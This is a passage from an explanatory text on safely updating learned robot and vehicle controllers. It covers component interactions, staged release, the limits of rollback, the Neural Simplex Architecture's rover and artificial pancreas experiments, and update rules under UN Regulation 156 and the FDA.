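The old weights and the new software each passed their tests as part of a complete version, but together they send the machine over the drop. The shield may not prevent this, because if it recognises A by checking that the second reading is above 0.7, it now mistakes A for B and allows the turn. It makes the same mistake with the new weights, but nobody notices because that network goes straight anyway.

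In their survey of self-improving robots, Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend assessing the network, observation processing, monitor, backup controller and the interface that passes actions to the machine together. The table shows how their advice applies to each part.

| What changes | How it can undermine earlier evidence | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The machine reaches different states | Safety in old and current conditions, and the monitor's errors |
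| Observation processing | The same number now means something else | Every component that uses the readings |
| Shield | The network meets different corrections | Whether a safe action is always available, and how the network behaves with the new corrections |
| Monitor | Warnings may come later or not at all | Missed hazards and delay, compared with the time the backup needs |
| Backup controller | It may be unable to recover from the state in which it takes over | Recovery from all such states |
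| Hardware | The machine may respond differently | Sensor errors, actuator limits and timing |

Testing two components separately can miss a fault that depends on both. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres a second and its backup controller needs 12 metres to stop it. The old monitor raised the alarm 13 metres before an obstacle. A new monitor gives fewer false alarms but takes 0.2 seconds longer, so the alarm comes at 11 metres and the car crashes. The new monitor detects every obstacle and the backup controller stops the car within 12 metres, so both could pass their own tests.

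A monitor can also become unreliable when only the network changes. Zhou and colleagues describe SAFE, a detector that predicts failures from a robot network's internal features. Its calibration limits false alarms on successful runs if new runs are statistically interchangeable with the calibration runs. An update can break that condition by changing the features or the states the robot visits. Even when the condition holds, the calibration doesn't guarantee that SAFE will detect a failure.

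Zhou and colleagues compiled these checks from many separate studies, most of which tested single components. There is little evidence yet on how well the checks preserve safety over a long series of updates.

### Accepting an update and authorising its use

Zhou and colleagues distinguish accepting an update from releasing it. Later training starts from an accepted update, whereas the machine is authorised to run a released update under stated conditions and with stated safeguards.

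An owner can accept an update without releasing it. For example, a controller may have improved enough in simulation to be worth training further, even though nobody has tried it on the real machine. An owner can also authorise a restricted trial to collect the evidence needed to accept or reject a candidate.

An update that improves a controller's score may be worth accepting as a starting point for further training, even if the controller is not safe enough to release. For example, a controller that falls in 5 per cent of runs is a better starting point than one that falls in 10 per cent, but it is still too dangerous to use.

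The release should state its conditions clearly enough for a monitor to check them. It might cover dry floors, speeds below 1 metre a second and one version of each component. If the floor gets wet, the release no longer applies, even though the network is the same.

Trials carry physical risk even when the owner rejects the candidate. If each of ten candidate controllers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident during its trial, the chance of at least one accident is about 1 per cent. Zhou and colleagues distinguish this risk from the chance of accepting a bad controller, which the statistical bounds on repeated tests address.

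### Release in steps

An owner can limit the harm from undetected faults by giving the new controller control gradually.

| Step | Controller in charge | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | old | Unsafe proposals in states the old controller reaches, and late or missing outputs | The consequences of the new controller's actions |
| Limited operation | new, with restrictions | Faults that build up over several actions, and failed handovers to the backup | Rare faults, and faults outside the restrictions |
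| Monitored expansion | new, on more machines or in more conditions | Rarer faults, and differences between machines | Faults too rare for the total running time |
| Return to the old version | old | Whether the problem stops without the update | Faults in other components that the old controller doesn't expose |

In shadow running, the new network receives the real sensor readings and proposes actions, but the old network controls the machine. The engineer logs both networks' proposals and runs the shield's check on each. If the machine is at A in one of every 1,000 steps, a log of 3,000 steps has about a 95 per cent chance of including A. The engineer would then see a retrained network propose the right turn there, without the machine falling. Because the new program runs on the machine's own computer, the engineer can also see from the log whether its outputs arrive too late.

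While the old controller still drives the machine, a log of the new controller's commands covers only the situations that the old controller reaches. Suppose a car's new controller accelerates slightly harder at every step. The log shows only a small difference each time, because the car never reaches the speed that the new controller would have built up after a minute. An engineer therefore can't learn from the log how the new controller would brake at that speed. The log also contains no data from places that the old controller avoids.

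Limited operation fills some of these gaps. The new controller drives the machine with the shield on, but at low speed, in a fenced area or under supervision. Good results under these restrictions may not hold without them. For example, a car that can stop within 3 metres when travelling at 5 metres per second needs 12 metres at 10 metres per second with the same brakes.

The log has to include every correction by the shield or a supervisor. Zhou and colleagues warn that if corrections are missing from the log, runs that succeeded with help can make a controller look safe on its own.

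A short trial will often miss a rare fault. If a new controller causes an average of one accident per 1,000 hours of operation, five machines running for 100 hours each have only a 39 per cent chance of at least one accident between them. If the owner then expands to 200 machines, the same fault will cause an accident every five hours on average. If it takes ten hours to notice the first accident and stop the fleet, an average of two more will happen in that time. With 20 machines, the average would be 0.2. This is the main reason to expand slowly even after a successful trial.

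Waiting for accidents is also a poor way to monitor a fleet. Zhou and colleagues recommend recording near misses, missed failures, delays in intervening and whether recoveries succeed, as well as accidents. They warn against raising an alarm threshold just to reduce interventions, because this can hide declining safety. An owner who decides in advance which results will stop the expansion is less likely to explain them away later.

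Some machines should keep the old version for comparison. If interventions rise on all the machines after a week of rain, the weather is the likely cause. If they rise only on the updated machines in the same conditions, the update is the more likely cause.

### What a return to the old version can't undo

Returning to the old version is quick only if the owner has kept all of its components. Restoring only the old weights on the two-position machine would leave the new sensor software in place, and the machine would fall at A.

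The old controller also has to take over in a state it can handle. If the new controller has brought a car to 20 metres a second and the old one is safe only up to 10, switching immediately could cause an accident. A backup controller may have to slow the car first.

As Zhou and colleagues point out, restoring an old policy can't reverse a mechanical fault or a change in friction. Suppose the old controller starts braking 25 metres before an edge, which was safe when the car needed 20 metres to stop. If the brakes have worn and the car now needs 30 metres, the old controller will drive it over the edge. The owner may have retrained the network because of this wear, and the car then has to stay out of use until another version is ready.

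Data recorded while the new version was running also remains after a return to the old one. A learned shield may have changed its settings in response to those runs, and the records may be in the training data for the next update. If the shield corrected a right turn at A but the turn was recorded with full reward, later training could bring the fault back. The engineer therefore has to relabel or remove such records.

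### Neural Simplex

The release steps above assume that the weights stay fixed while the machine is in use. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that retrains the network during operation. It extends Simplex, an older design in which a trusted backup controller takes over when a more capable but unproven controller proposes a dangerous action. In Simplex, the backup then stayed in control until someone re-enabled the other controller by hand.

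Before each action, a decision module checks whether the action could take the machine, within one time step, to a state from which the backup can't keep it safe. Phan and colleagues call such an action unrecoverable. Their main example is a simulated rover that drives to a target through a field of obstacles. The backup starts by braking as hard as possible, so from speed v with deceleration a, the rover stops in

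v² / (2a)

The rover's top speed is 0.8 metres a second and it decelerates at 1.6 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.2 metres to stop from top speed. It must stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, with another 0.01 metres added to allow for gaps between its distance sensors. At top speed, the network therefore keeps control only if the nearest obstacle will still be at least 0.41 metres away after the next step. At half speed, the limit is 0.26 metres. Once the rover has stopped, the backup turns it in a random safe direction and drives it on until it has to brake again or the network can take over.

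While the backup drives, the network runs in shadow mode and keeps learning. At each step it outputs an action, and a simulator calculates where that action would have taken the rover. An unrecoverable action receives a reward of −20,000, reaching the target receives 10,000, and any other action receives a penalty of 1 plus 20 times the distance to the target. The network learns from its unsafe actions without the rover carrying them out. Phan and colleagues start this retraining with the million records left over from the original training, which they found made retraining more stable. Reusing these records is a form of rehearsal, so it may also reduce forgetting.

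A test on a simulated pendulum supports training on the unsafe proposals. Networks that learned only from the backup's corrections proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while networks that learned from penalised proposals did so in none. Both results held for two learning algorithms. But the penalty wasn't the only difference, because training runs with the penalty also ended at the first unsafe proposal, while the others continued after the correction.

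The rover's network regains control when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. This is the 0.41 metres needed at top speed plus the 0.4 metres the rover can cover in five time steps. The extra 0.4 metres prevents rapid switching back and forth. The condition doesn't depend on whether retraining has improved the network. New weights go into use without an acceptance test, so safety depends on the decision module, which still checks every action.

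Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting positions. The backup took over in 456 of these runs, which produced about 71,000 updates to the network. They then tested four versions of the network without the backup, each from the same 1,000 starting positions.

| | Before retraining | 20,000 updates | 50,000 updates | 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unrecoverable action | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
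| Runs that ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Average return | −9,137 | −9,969 | −5,315 | −684 |

The final network was much better than the original, and it improved more than a network that continued its original training for another 3 million steps. It still proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs, so it needed the backup. Partway through retraining, after 20,000 updates, the average return was lower than before retraining and more runs timed out. A machine that deploys every update will sometimes run a version that performs worse than the original.

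The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the table doesn't show how well the network would work at a new site. Phan and colleagues note that the network performs well, but not perfectly, with other obstacle fields.

Phan and colleagues' second example is an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. Here the backup turns off the insulin pump, and the network regains control only if a simulation of its next ten steps contains no unrecoverable action. They deliberately started with a poorly trained network. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test from 1,000 starting states, the original network proposed an unrecoverable action every time and the retrained one never did. The paper reports 61 updates, but there would have been at least 250 if the network was updated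 once for each step under the backup's control.

The guarantee for the artificial pancreas covers only low blood sugar. Turning off the insulin pump can't lower blood sugar that is already too high, and the switching test doesn't check for high blood sugar.

Phan and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that both controllers have access to the machine's full state and that the model used for the switching test is correct. If wear reduced the rover's deceleration below 0.78 metres per second squared, the rover would need more than 0.41 metres to stop from top speed. It could then hit an obstacle even if the backup took over on time. Retraining wouldn't correct this, because the penalties would depend on the same wrong stopping distance. Phan and colleagues leave such differences between the model and the real machine to future work.

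### Official rules for updates

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates to cars, lorries and several other kinds of vehicle. The European Union's Official Journal reprinted the original version for information, in Spanish as *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), but only the text issued by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) has legal effect. On 4 June 2026, amendments became binding on all countries that apply the regulation, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026). Manufacturers may have to change their update procedures to comply, according to GlobalAutoRegs' tracking page, *UN R156* (2025). The requirements below come from the 2021 version.

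The regulation defines software as digital data and instructions in an electronic control system, so a package of new network weights appears to count as an update. It is less clear whether the definition covers a controller that changes its own weights on the road, as in Neural Simplex, because the manufacturer doesn't send the vehicle a package.

Manufacturers need a certificate for their update procedures, which is valid for up to three years. These procedures must allow them to:

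- identify how the updated system and other systems depend on each other;
- confirm before release that the update is compatible with the last known hardware and software of the vehicles that will receive it;
- assess whether the update affects an approved system or any other system that the vehicle needs to operate safely;
- determine whether earlier test results still cover the vehicle.

The manufacturer must also record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, the conditions for installing it, and confirmation that it has passed verification and validation.

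These duties overlap with the joint checks that Zhou and colleagues recommend. But the 2021 version sets no maximum accident rate and lets the manufacturer choose the tests. The manufacturer has to show that the verification process is adequate. It may also decide not to notify the approval authority of an update. The authority has to review such decisions periodically, but it can do so by checking a sample.

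If a wireless update fails or stops partway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or reach a safe state, and it must have enough power to do so before the update begins. These requirements don't cover an update that installs correctly but makes the vehicle drive dangerously, so a manufacturer that complies may still have no quick way to withdraw a bad controller.

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) advises manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices to describe future updates in a plan before the device goes on sale. The plan should set out the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and installing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without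 a new submission for each one.

The FDA therefore judges the validation method before the update exists, which makes that method especially important. A plan for an artificial pancreas that retrained itself would have to explain how the manufacturer validates the new weights. In Phan and colleagues' experiment, the retrained network regained control after only one check, a simulation of its next ten steps.
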